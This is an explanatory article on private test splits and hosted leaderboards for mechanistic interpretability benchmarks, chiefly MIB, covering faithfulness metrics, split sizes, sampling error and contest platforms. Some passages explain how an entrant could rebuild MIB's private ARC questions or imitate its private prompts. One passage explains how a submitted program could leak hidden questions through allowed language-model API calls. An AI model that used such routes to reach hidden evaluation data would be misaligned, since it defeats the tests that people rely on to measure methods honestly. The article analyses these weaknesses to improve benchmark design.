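# Hidden test sets and submission-limited leaderboards for interpretability benchmarks

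## What an interpretability benchmark scores, and how the scores can mislead

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computations of a neural network, usually a language model, produce its behaviour. An interpretability benchmark compares the many proposed methods for finding those computations, using fixed tasks, fixed models and a fixed scoring rule. Some benchmarks publish only part of their test data. Their maintainers keep the rest on a server that returns a score for each submission, and they limit how often anyone may submit. The main example is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). This arrangement comes from machine-learning contests, where it keeps entrants from fitting their entries to the test. How well it works for interpretability depends on what the benchmark scores, and an explanation of a network is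 less straightforward to score than a prediction.

### What a method produces

MIB has two tracks. In the first, a method outputs a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. The components are mostly attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and the layers between them, which transform the information at each position. Most methods give every connection an importance score and keep the highest-scoring ones, so a single method yields circuits of many sizes, from tiny to nearly the full model.

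The best-known circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and a simple procedure finds it: list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out most of this procedure. The circuit did well on several of their own checks but failed the hardest ones, so even this much-studied task has no known correct circuit to score against.

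The second track starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity, called a causal variable, such as the carried one in two-digit addition. The method has to find where the model represents this variable. It outputs a featurizer, a function that rewrites one of the model's hidden vectors in new coordinates, and a location consisting of the layer, the position in the text, and the coordinates that hold the variable. The featurizer can be as simple as a rotation, but it needs an inverse so that the scorer can change a coordinate and convert the result back into a hidden vector the model can use.

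### Activation patching on one prompt

Both tracks rely on an experiment called activation patching. The experimenter starts with a prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and writes a counterfactual input, which is a version with something changed. If the counterfactual input is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John".

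*PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, describes the experiment as three runs of the model. In one, the model processes the counterfactual prompt, and the experimenter saves its activations, the numbers that each component passes on. In another, the model processes the original prompt, for comparison. In the last, it processes the original prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Mary" towards "John", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

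Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch traces only the difference between two prompts. The swap above picks out components that track which of the two people is giving. It misses any component that only registers that a name should come next, since that is true of both prompts. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" instead, so that no name occurs twice, picks out the components that detect the repetition. The choice of counterfactual inputs therefore partly determines what the experiment tests.

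To test a whole circuit, MIB's scorer runs the original prompt and patches every component outside the circuit, replacing its activations with those from the counterfactual run. The circuit's components compute as usual. The patched activations push the model towards "John", so if it still answers "Mary", the circuit was enough to produce that answer.

### From one patch to a score

Faithfulness turns this into a number. A language model gives every candidate next word a raw score, its logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Let m be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Then the faithfulness of a circuit C in a full model N is

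f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(∅) is the value when the scorer has overwritten everything and no circuit remains. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" by 3.6, close to the average of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. With everything overwritten it prefers "John" by 3.4, so m(∅) is −3.4. With only the circuit intact it prefers "Mary" by 2.2. The faithfulness is (2.2 + 3.4) / (3.6 + 3.4) = 5.6 / 7.0 = 0.8, and the circuit has recovered 80% of the gap. In practice the scorer uses many prompts.

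Faithfulness can exceed 1. If the circuit alone preferred "Mary" by 5.0, its faithfulness would be 8.4 / 7.0 = 1.2. This happens in real models because some components lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that do this, and a circuit that leaves them out can score higher on the task than the model it is meant to explain.

MIB therefore reports two figures, each of which covers circuits of many sizes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives them as integrals, with C_k for the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the model's connections:

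CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. CPR suits someone who wants the parts that make the model good at the task, while CMD is for reproducing what the model does, including its mistakes.

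CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at every size up to half the model and 1 beyond that. Its CPR is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 and its CMD is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Method B's circuits have the same faithfulness up to half the model and then overshoot to 1.5. Method B has a better CPR, 1.0, but a worse CMD, 0.5.

Real results show the same split. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one submission to a contest held on MIB was strongest on CMD and another on CPR, with no clear winner. One baseline method reached a CPR of 3.20 on the names task, far above anything that faithful copying could give. On CMD, the leading methods score almost the same. For the names task in GPT-2 small, they all scored 0.02 or 0.03, while random circuits scored 0.75.

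The causal variable track uses interchange intervention accuracy. In one example pair, the base sum is 13 + 25 and the counterfactual is 17 + 28. Adding the ones digits produces a carry of one in the counterfactual but not in the base, so giving the base sum the counterfactual's carry would change its answer from 38 to 48. The scorer tries to make this change inside the language model. It runs the model on 17 + 28, passes the hidden vector at the chosen location through the featurizer, and saves the coordinates that supposedly hold the carry. Then it runs the model on 13 + 25, overwrites those coordinates with the saved values, applies the inverse featurizer and lets the run finish. The pair counts as a success if the model answers 48, and the accuracy is the share of pairs that succeed.

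Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the hidden vector, was the strongest of MIB's original baselines. For the carry variable in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, Arad and colleagues list its score as 54% on average across layers and 65% at the best layer.

### High scores without the right mechanism

A faithfulness score depends on how the scorer disables the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with small, reasonable-looking changes to the method. The median score rose well above 100% when they cut individual connections instead of whole components, and it fell when they replaced the disabled activations with ones from another prompt instead of averages over many prompts.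 Even under one fixed procedure, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average partly because prompts where it overshot offset prompts where it undershot.

Testing a circuit on a single prompt is also unreliable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a poor circuit's output can match the model's on one input by chance.

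MIB deals with the first problem by fixing the procedure, including which counterfactual goes with which prompt. This makes methods comparable, but it also gives every method developer the same procedure to optimize for. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry about that. They took pairs of equally large circuits from the same discovery method and checked whether the one with higher faithfulness on 100 validation prompts also gave the right answer more often on 100 new ones. For most tasks, "right" meant matching the full model's answer. Across four tasks in pretrained language models, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. Those figures use a faithfulness measure that compares whole output distributions. With the logit difference, which MIB's score is based on, the overall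 rate was 16.4%.

Their explanation is that overwriting everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own parts, so a circuit can score well because it works well with these artificial inputs. They tested this on 100 stubborn cases by restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. The wrongly preferred circuits were worse by only one or two percentage points on average, and with 100 prompts on each side, some of the reversals are probably sampling noise. Noise less easily explains the stubborn cases, where the ranking was wrong on both sets of prompts.

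In the causal variable track, a featurizer can score well by computing the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible featurizer can match any network to any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the names task with randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing. Arad and colleagues raise the same concern about a non-linear featurizer in their contest. It averaged 83% on a question about which continent a city is in, compared with 75% for DAS. They want more controls before anyone concludes that the model uses what the featurizer found. New test prompts would not settle the matter, because a featurizer that computes the variable itself may also do so on those prompts.

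### Splits, overfitting and Goodhart's law

Withheld data protects against a different failure. In MIB, researchers find their circuits or train their featurizers on each task's training split and compare settings on its validation split. The final measurement uses a public test set, which anyone can download, and, for nearly every task, a withheld "private test set" that only MIB's server uses.

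The division guards against overfitting, meaning gains on the examples at hand that do not carry over to new ones. A method fitted to prompts with only a few names may keep a connection that matters only for "Mary". The connection raises the score on those prompts but does nothing, or does harm, on a sentence about Priya and Tom. Choosing between settings has a similar effect. A researcher who tries thirty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score has selected partly for luck, so that score will overstate how well the method works. The test set also stops being a fair check if the researcher keeps going back to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting and points out that repeated evaluation is enough to cause it, even without leaked data.

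Goodhart's law is the general version of the problem. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. It credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with later generalizing the idea to say that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. The harm depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. If large gaps are rare, optimizing the measure still helps. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimization first stops helping and eventually makes things worse as large gaps become more common.

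MIB measures something like CMD on sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, but the goal is a method that finds real mechanisms in models and behaviours nobody has studied yet. A field that keeps studying the same tasks can end up making small gains on one family of prompts without getting better at anything else. MIB's choice of tasks partly guards against this. Mueller and colleagues picked the names task and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them heavily, and two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had not.

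A withheld split solves part of this problem. Unseen prompts of the same type will expose a circuit that fits particular names, but not a method that happens to suit short sentences about people handing each other things, or one that exploits how the scorer overwrites activations.

### Hidden labels and hidden inputs

In an ordinary machine-learning contest, the organisers hide the labels. For example, entrants might download a thousand chest X-rays without the diagnoses, run their models and send back predictions, which the organisers compare with the diagnoses they have kept. Entrants can't compute the score from the X-rays alone, because they would need a radiologist to diagnose them.

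MIB hides its test prompts and their counterfactual versions. The model weights and the metric are public. Hiding the labels would achieve nothing, since anyone who sees a prompt can tell what the answer is (“Mary”, for example), and anyone with the weights can compute the logits. There is also no known correct circuit to hide, except in one small extra model that its makers trained to contain one. Entrants upload a circuit or a featurizer, and the server runs it on prompts they have not seen.

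A leak would therefore give away more than it would in the X-ray contest. With the withheld prompts, an entrant could compute the official score themselves, as often as they liked, and fit a circuit to it. Even without a leak, an entrant can predict the score fairly well by writing similar prompts. Labelling a thousand new X-rays is expensive, but a thousand new sentences about two people in a shop can be generated in seconds from a template and a list of names. How well this works depends on how much the withheld prompts differ from the ones an outsider could write.

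## The withheld split: what MIB keeps private and how secret it is

A withheld split is a set of test examples that only the maintainers can read. They use it only to compute scores, not to fit methods or choose between versions of a method.

"Held out" is a looser term that covers any data researchers did not use to develop a method, even if anyone can download it. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI agents developed prediction models meant to be easy to interpret. The agents used 43 interpretability tests during development, and the researchers kept 157 others for a final check. An appendix lists all 157, so a later team could tune its models to them.

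Researchers are supposed to tune on a validation set and use a public test set only for measurement. Because the test set is public, anyone can check a published score, but only convention keeps researchers from tuning on it too. That convention is loose in MIB. Arad and colleagues write that the public test set is meant to speed up iteration on methods, which in practice makes it a second validation set.

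Some maintainers also put a canary string in their public files, a unique random sequence of characters that AI developers can search for in their training data to find and remove those files. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the test. A canary helps prevent models from accidentally learning the answers in training, but it doesn't stop a person from reading the file. It would do little for MIB, because entrants fit circuits and featurizers to four fixed models that are all older than the benchmark. Canaries matter more when a language model does the interpreting. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which tests an AI agent on explaining the parts of a given circuit, warns that leaked data can invalidate such results.

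*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Thai law, has a public validation split, a test split that is never published, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the test split if it leaks. Its makers drew the validation and test splits to be alike, so a model that does much better on the validation questions than on the test questions has probably trained on the validation questions.

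### The sizes of MIB's splits

Arad and colleagues list these sizes:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
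| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 in total | not listed separately |

IOI is the names task with Mary and John. The MCQA questions are about the colours of objects, and the ARC (AI2 Reasoning Challenge) questions are about school science. The RAVEL questions, which only the causal variable track uses, are about the country, continent and language of cities.

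For RAVEL, Arad and colleagues give a single test-set size, 1,000 examples, and don't say whether those examples are public or private. The facts about cities are public either way, and a member of the MIB team shares a RAVEL dataset on Hugging Face, which also hosts MIB's public files and leaderboard.

The IOI figure is also uncertain. An appendix to Mueller and colleagues' original MIB paper lists 10,000 examples per split, while Arad and colleagues list 1,000 for each test set. The maintainers may have shortened the test sets, as they did for arithmetic. A change note in mib-bench's public *arithmetic_addition* folder records a cut to 1,000 randomly selected test examples, and the *arithmetic_subtraction* folder has the same note.

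### What an outsider could reconstruct

The ARC questions are the least secret. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) published the whole set, including 1,172 Challenge and 2,376 Easy test questions. MIB's two halves add up to exactly those numbers (586 + 586 = 1,172 and 1,188 + 1,188 = 2,376), and the training and validation sizes match as well. MIB's maintainers appear to have cut ARC's test set in half, published one half and withheld the other.

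If so, anyone can recover the private questions by downloading ARC's 1,172 Challenge test questions and deleting the 586 that appear in MIB's public test file. The file sizes are consistent with this. The test file in MIB's *arc_challenge* folder is 2.07 megabytes, or about 3.5 kilobytes per question if it holds 586 questions. The training and validation files have nearly the same size per question, so the test file probably holds half of ARC's test set rather than all of it. ARC's own test set is still in ordinary use. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses all 1,172 Challenge test questions to compare language models.

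Matching counts are strong evidence but not proof, since the maintainers could have swapped some questions for new ones. Subtraction also wouldn't reveal which counterfactual input goes with each private question. But an entrant could imitate the 586 examples in the public half, which show how the maintainers construct counterfactuals.

The arithmetic operands have at most two digits, so an outsider can list all 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible additions. Each test example also has a counterfactual, which allows up to 100 million combinations, too many for an entrant to guess which thousand the maintainers picked. The entrant can still estimate a circuit's average score over the whole population by running it on a large random sample of additions, with counterfactuals like the public ones. If the maintainers drew the private examples at random from the same population, the private score will differ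 from this average only through random sampling variation.

IOI has better protection. According to Arad and colleagues, the private prompts use names and direct objects that appear in neither the public training data nor the public test set. Mueller and colleagues also changed the sentence templates. The private score therefore tests whether a circuit found on the public prompts also works with new names, objects and wording.

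An outsider could still imitate the private IOI data fairly closely. Every name in MIB's IOI data has to be a single token (a piece of text the model processes as one unit) in all four of MIB's models. The models' vocabularies are public, so an outsider could list the names that appear in all four and remove those in the public files. The private names should be among the rest. The templates would be harder to guess.

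Using different names and templates also makes a gap between public and private scores harder to interpret. In *NitiBench+*, such a gap suggests training on the public questions, because the splits are otherwise alike. In MIB's IOI task, a lower private score could mean that the entrant overfitted the public prompts or that the new sentences are harder for the circuit. Maintainers could distinguish these explanations by withholding two sets, one like the public data and one unlike it.

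Each MCQA prompt contains everything the model needs to answer, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four colours. An outsider can write many similar questions by combining objects with colours, so keeping the set private hides only the particular 50 questions. With so few questions, noise is a bigger problem than the limited secrecy.

### The sampling error of a private score

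Interchange intervention accuracy is a share of successes, so its sampling error has a simple formula. If a method's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent pairs of prompts, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For an accuracy of 90% and 50 pairs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042, so the margin is about 8 percentage points either way. With 1,000 pairs it is about 2 points. The 586 private questions in ARC Challenge give a margin of 2.4 points.

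The formula is rough for MCQA because only five failures are expected. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for such small counts, gives a range of 79% to 96% for a method that succeeds on 45 of 50 pairs. The scorer can run more trials by pairing each question with several counterfactuals, but trials that share a question aren't independent, so the margin shrinks less than it would with the same number of independent trials.

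For arithmetic, an entrant who has measured a featurizer's accuracy on a very large sample of additions can predict its private score to within about the same 2-point margin, without seeing any of the private examples.

Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than their separate margins of error suggest, because a prompt that is difficult for one method is often difficult for the other. A paired test therefore looks only at the prompts where the two methods disagree. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, plan to use one, McNemar's test, to compare the final entries in an interpretability contest. Suppose method A succeeds on 46 of 50 MCQA pairs and method B on 42, and they disagree on six pairs, with A right on five of those. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right on any pair where they disagree. A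 split at least this uneven would then occur 22% of the time, so an eight-point lead on 50 questions can easily be luck.

The margin of error for a circuit score needs a different calculation because faithfulness isn't a share of successes. Štefánik and colleagues plan to use a bootstrap for their own scores, and the same method would work here. It draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score depends on which prompts are in the test. Arad and colleagues give no margins of error in their tables of circuit scores. On MCQA in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B, seven methods have a CMD between 0.04 and 0.08, where lower is better, and the 50 private prompts may be too few to rank them reliably.

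### New prompts are not new tasks

More private prompts from the same templates would reduce this noise, but they would not show that a method works on a new task or in another model. With a thousand IOI prompts, we can measure quite precisely how well one circuit does on IOI in GPT-2 small. Together, those prompts still count as only one observation of whether the method that found the circuit works in general.

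The private scores in Arad and colleagues' tables show how much a method's performance can depend on the model. Isolating Path Effects (IPE), which looks for whole paths through the model instead of separate connections, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, tied for the best. On the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. Another entry scored 0.07 on MCQA in Google's Gemma-2 2B and 0.45 in Llama-3.1 8B. Testing IPE on more prompts in GPT-2 could not have revealed its weakness in Qwen.

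Data from a template can also have its own regularities. Clark and colleagues made this point about earlier question-answering datasets generated from simulated worlds. Neural networks are good at learning the process that produced such data, and can score very well without getting better at understanding language. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related problem in a Kaggle contest. When one generator produces both training and test data, a model that trains on the data repeatedly can reach a near-perfect training score by memorizing. The author therefore trained on synthetic problems with different values and measured accuracy on unseen ones. MIB uses new names and objects in IOI for the same reason.

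A good score on the private test set also doesn't show that a method has found the right mechanism. One reason Geng and colleagues give for testing circuits on unseen prompts is that different circuits can pass if they reproduce the same behaviour. That is fair to methods that find unexpected circuits, but if two quite different circuits pass, we can't tell from the scores which one the model uses.

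### Reasons to withhold data anyway

The private split mainly protects against accidental tuning. Suppose a researcher has eight versions of a featurizer, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and picks the one that does best on the 50 public MCQA questions. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 96% on those questions on average, but its expected score on 50 private questions is still 90%. With 1,000 public questions, the inflation would be a little over one point. Real versions of the same method tend to make similar mistakes, which also reduces the inflation. The private split removes it even if the private questions are easy to imitate, as long as nobody has used them to choose a version. That protection weakens with repeated submissions because every returned score reveals a little about the hidden set, as *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite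 Imaging* (2026) explains.

The server also makes results comparable, because it runs every team's circuits on the same prompts with the same counterfactuals and code. A fixed public test set could do most of this, but readers would have to trust each team to run the scorer correctly and report the result they got. A team that wrote its own test prompts could also keep writing new ones until its method looked good.

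It remains unclear how large the benefit is for circuits. *NitiBench+* cites GSM1k, a private reconstruction of a public arithmetic benchmark, on which several families of language models did up to 13 percent worse than on the original. But language models have billions of adjustable parameters and may have trained on the public questions. A circuit is a selection of existing connections, usually based on a single ranking, so it has less room to memorize prompts than a language model or a non-linear featurizer. Arad and colleagues report only private scores for circuits, so their results don't show how much a circuit's score falls between the public and private tests. The maintainers could easily publish both scores, though for IOI the change of names and templates would complicate the comparison.

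### What other interpretability benchmarks withhold

Most other interpretability benchmarks make all their data public. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists RAVEL, SAEBench and AxBench alongside MIB as benchmarks that test interpretability methods by intervening on models.

*SAEBench* (2025) evaluates sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's hidden vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its developers publish results on a website, and outsiders can run the evaluation themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an outside team ran it and compared their scores with the official ones. All but one of the scores were within 0.012 of the official values, and the exception differed by 0.042. If SAEBench had used a withheld split, only its maintainers could have rerun the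 test on the same data.

*AxBench* (2025) tests whether a method can detect a concept in a model or steer the model towards it. A language model generates both the training and the evaluation examples from short descriptions of the concepts. The evaluation data for at least ten concepts are open, since *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) scored its own method on 768 of those examples. AxBench also defines a test on concepts a method wasn't trained on, but according to *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), AxBench's developers never released the list of those concepts. *Beyond Steering Vector* therefore had to set aside 500 concepts of its own and test on 100 of them. It took the scores of competing methods from earlier papers, which may have used different concepts. Withholding the list without providing a server to score submissions is worse than publishing it, because it prevents fair comparisons and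 doesn't give anyone a hidden test.

InterpBench consists of small models trained to contain known circuits, and both the models and the circuits are public. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes both InterpBench and MIB as benchmarks with fixed datasets, but InterpBench has no private half. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use a similar method for sparse autoencoders, generating synthetic data from features they chose and supplying those features with the benchmark. They do this partly because they consider existing tests on language models too noisy to tell good designs apart.

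Two projects from 2026 do withhold data. NeuroMIB, a separate benchmark despite its name, tests interpretability methods on simulated activity from populations of neurons. It has a public and a private phase on EvalAI, a platform for hosting contests. NeuroMIB's *Benchmark Design* page describes a public repository with the code for generating data and scoring results. Outsiders can therefore generate as many practice cases as they like, much as they can with MIB's arithmetic, but they still wouldn't know the mechanism planted in each private case.

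The AIMO Interpretability Challenge keeps its test set more secret than MIB does. Entrants get an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a language model that solves it. They use the model's internal activity or its outputs to predict whether it will still succeed when the organisers change the problem in specified ways. The organisers release 150 problems for training and keep 30 for the test. Only submitted programs can read the test problems, and those programs run on the organisers' servers. The organisers describe the 30 as unpublished, but elsewhere in their proposal they guarantee this for only half of the problems in each split.

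Keeping the problems hidden matters here because entrants can access the models. An entrant who had a test problem could write variations of it, run the model on them, and work out the right prediction without any interpretability. New olympiad problems are much harder to produce than sentences about Mary and John, so outsiders can't easily imitate the test set either. The drawback is that the test set is small. Štefánik and colleagues plan to use at least eight models, which gives about 240 test cases from the 30 problems. If the cases were independent, an entry with 70% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 6 points. If all the models reacted alike to each problem, only 30 cases would be independent and the margin would be about 16 points.

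## Hosted scoring: from Kaggle and CodaLab to the MIB leaderboard

In hosted scoring, the maintainers or a contest platform run the evaluation and return a score without releasing the hidden data. The entrant may submit a file of predictions, a program, or a finished object such as a circuit. The type of submission affects how much the host can learn about the method and how much the entrant can learn about the hidden data.

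### Uploading predictions

When only the labels are secret, as in the chest X-ray contest, entrants can download the test inputs and upload a file of answers.

The Netflix Prize (2006–2009) made this format famous. Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. Entrants predicted about 2.8 million withheld ratings, which Netflix had divided in half. A public leaderboard showed scores on the "quiz" half, while scores on the "test" half decided the prize. Entrants didn't know which ratings were in which half, so they couldn't treat the two differently. A team called The Ensemble finished narrowly ahead on the quiz half. On the test half it tied to four decimal places with BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which won because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier.

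Kaggle, a contest platform that opened in 2010, uses the same design. Its "public leaderboard" shows scores on one part of the test set during the contest, and its "private leaderboard" shows scores on the rest after the contest closes. Kaggle keeps the labels of both parts secret, so the first part is public only in the sense that entrants see their scores on it, whereas anyone can download MIB's public test set, answers included.

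The host can learn almost nothing about a method from a file of predictions. In the chest X-ray contest, an entrant could pay a radiologist to fill in the answers, and the file would look the same. Entrants can also study the test inputs or train further on them. Publishing inputs can harm the people they describe. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010, after researchers matched some of its anonymised customers to public film reviews and customers sued.

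On the other hand, this kind of scoring costs very little. AcuBench, a small benchmark for recommending acupuncture points, has no scoring server. Its operator keeps the answers on a local computer, runs a script on each file of predictions and posts the result on a web page. The operator built those answers from AcuKG, an existing resource, so their secrecy also depends on how easily an entrant could rebuild them.

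### Uploading a program

If entrants send a program, the host can keep the test inputs secret as well. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, worked this way from 2016. Teams uploaded their models and code to CodaLab, a platform for sharing and running experiments, and the Stanford researchers ran them on a test set they never released. CodaLab also had a contest-hosting service, since succeeded by Codabench. EvalAI, which hosts NeuroMIB, accepts both prediction files and packaged programs. Kaggle later added code competitions, which rerun each entrant's notebook on hidden inputs, usually without internet access and with a time limit of several hours.

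A current example is Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which opened on Codabench in September 2026 and was scheduled to close on 30 November. Entrants write a function that takes a description of an AI system and a benchmark question, and returns the probability that the system answered correctly. The platform tests the function against recorded answers that the organisers have never released. It scores the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a function that always returns 0.5 scores 0.25.

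Each submission is scored on a new random sample of up to 1,000 recorded answers, so two scores can differ by chance. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the standard error of one score is 0.2 / √1000 ≈ 0.006, and that of the difference between two scores is about 0.009. A score improvement of 0.005 may therefore be due to chance.

The organisers also let a program choose some answers to see before it predicts the others. This wouldn't work with uploaded predictions, because the entrant would see those answers too. When the program runs on the platform, the answers stay there, provided the program can't send them out.

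A host that accepts programs therefore has to control everything that leaves the machine. The Stanford platform blocks all network traffic except requests to language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, which programs make with the entrant's own account keys. This exception could leak hidden questions, because a program can put one into a request, and the entrant can read it later if the company lets customers look up their past requests. The outcome would still be secret, and Stanford AIMS forbids any attempt to recover hidden labels, but that rule is harder to enforce than a blocked connection.

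Error messages and logs can leak data in the same way, but suppressing them makes it hard for honest entrants to find out why a program failed. Hosts can also make mistakes. In one contest on the platform AIcrowd, a preliminary check used an outdated computing budget of 10 billion operations instead of the real 68 billion, so it rejected valid entries that had run within the limit on their makers' machines. According to AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions* thread, the organisers found the error after an entrant asked about it, and regraded the affected entries.

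In return for this work, the host gets the program itself, so it can inspect the code, rerun it on new data and check that nobody filled in answers by hand. Stanford's organisers planned to review the top entries manually, and the ten best teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking.

### Uploading a circuit or a featurizer

MIB's entrants run their discovery methods on their own computers and upload only the resulting circuit or featurizer. A circuit is just a list of connections or scores, so it can't read or transmit the private prompts.

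The host doesn't see the method, however. MIB is meant to compare ways of finding circuits, but its server can't detect whether a circuit came from an automatic procedure, months of manual adjustment, or a search that used a thousand times more computing power than its rivals. Arad and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that they didn't compare the methods' running times. A host could learn more by asking for the program that finds the circuits and running it on a new task, but this would be much more expensive.

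An entrant who uses one of MIB's standard featurizer types can upload the trained featurizer, its inverse and the list of coordinates that hold the variable. Anyone with a new type must also upload Python code to load it. Entrants can add a script that chooses where in the text the scorer intervenes, and the positions may differ for each example. This script has to read the private prompts, so the causal variable track needs much the same precautions as a code contest. Even a file of circuit scores can be unsafe if it is in PyTorch's .pt format, because it can contain code that runs when the file is loaded unless the loader blocks it.

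### One submission from upload to queue

Suppose a researcher has a new way of scoring the connections in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. They run it on MIB's training prompts and upload the results to a Hugging Face repository, with one folder for each combination of model and task. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call for entries to a contest on MIB, gives "ioi_gpt2" as an example folder name.

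Each folder can contain a single file with an importance score for every component or connection. The server then builds nine circuits from it by keeping the highest-scoring parts, up to 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's connections. Alternatively, the researcher can upload nine files that list the parts of each circuit. This suits methods that choose a different set of connections for each size instead of ranking them on a single scale.

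Some methods select whole components or single coordinates of a hidden vector instead of connections, so the percentages need a common unit. MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections and a coordinate as the corresponding fraction of them. For example, hidden vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 coordinates, so if a circuit keeps 192 coordinates of a component with 100 outgoing connections, MIB counts them as 100 × 192 / 768 = 25 connections.

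The researcher then opens the leaderboard's submission page, chooses a track, pastes the link to the repository and enters a method name and an email address. For a circuit, the researcher also chooses between connections, components and single coordinates. The leaderboard's code on Hugging Face checks the format of the files and whether the account has used up its two valid submissions for the week. Some problems block the submission, while others produce a warning that the researcher can override. An accepted entry gets a random identifier, which the researcher needs to withdraw the entry from the queue.

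The web page adds the request to a queue of pending evaluations, and the organisers score the circuits separately by running them on the private prompts. The page restarts every half hour to load new results, but according to its submission policy, the queues can take up to an hour to update. Scoring takes as long as the organisers need to find a suitable machine and run the models.

In the causal variable track, an entrant can submit a location and a featurizer for each layer of the model. The leaderboard then shows the average score over layers and the score at the best layer. The best-layer score is inflated even on the private split, because the private scores determine which layer is chosen. Picking the best of several featurizers would inflate a score in the same way. Entrants could avoid this by using validation data to name their best layer in advance.

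### From nine circuits to a place in the table

CPR and CMD are integrals over all circuit sizes, but the server has only nine points, so it approximates each integral with a sum. The scores of random circuits suggest that it joins neighbouring points with straight lines and uses the full model, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition, as the last point. If random circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50%, the area between their curve and 1 is 0.5 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, a total of 0.75. Arad and colleagues list the same CMD for random circuits on the names task in GPT-2 small.

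On this reading, the largest circuit, with 50% of the connections, has a weight of 0.4 in the final score because it affects the area on both sides of the 50% mark. The 20% circuit has a weight of 0.2, the seven smaller circuits together have about 0.15, and the full model has the other 0.25. Interpretability researchers usually want small circuits because a person has some chance of understanding them, yet a 1% circuit has a weight of less than 0.01. Small circuits still matter among the leading methods, because a CMD of 0.02 is hard to reach unless the circuits already work at about 2% of the connections.

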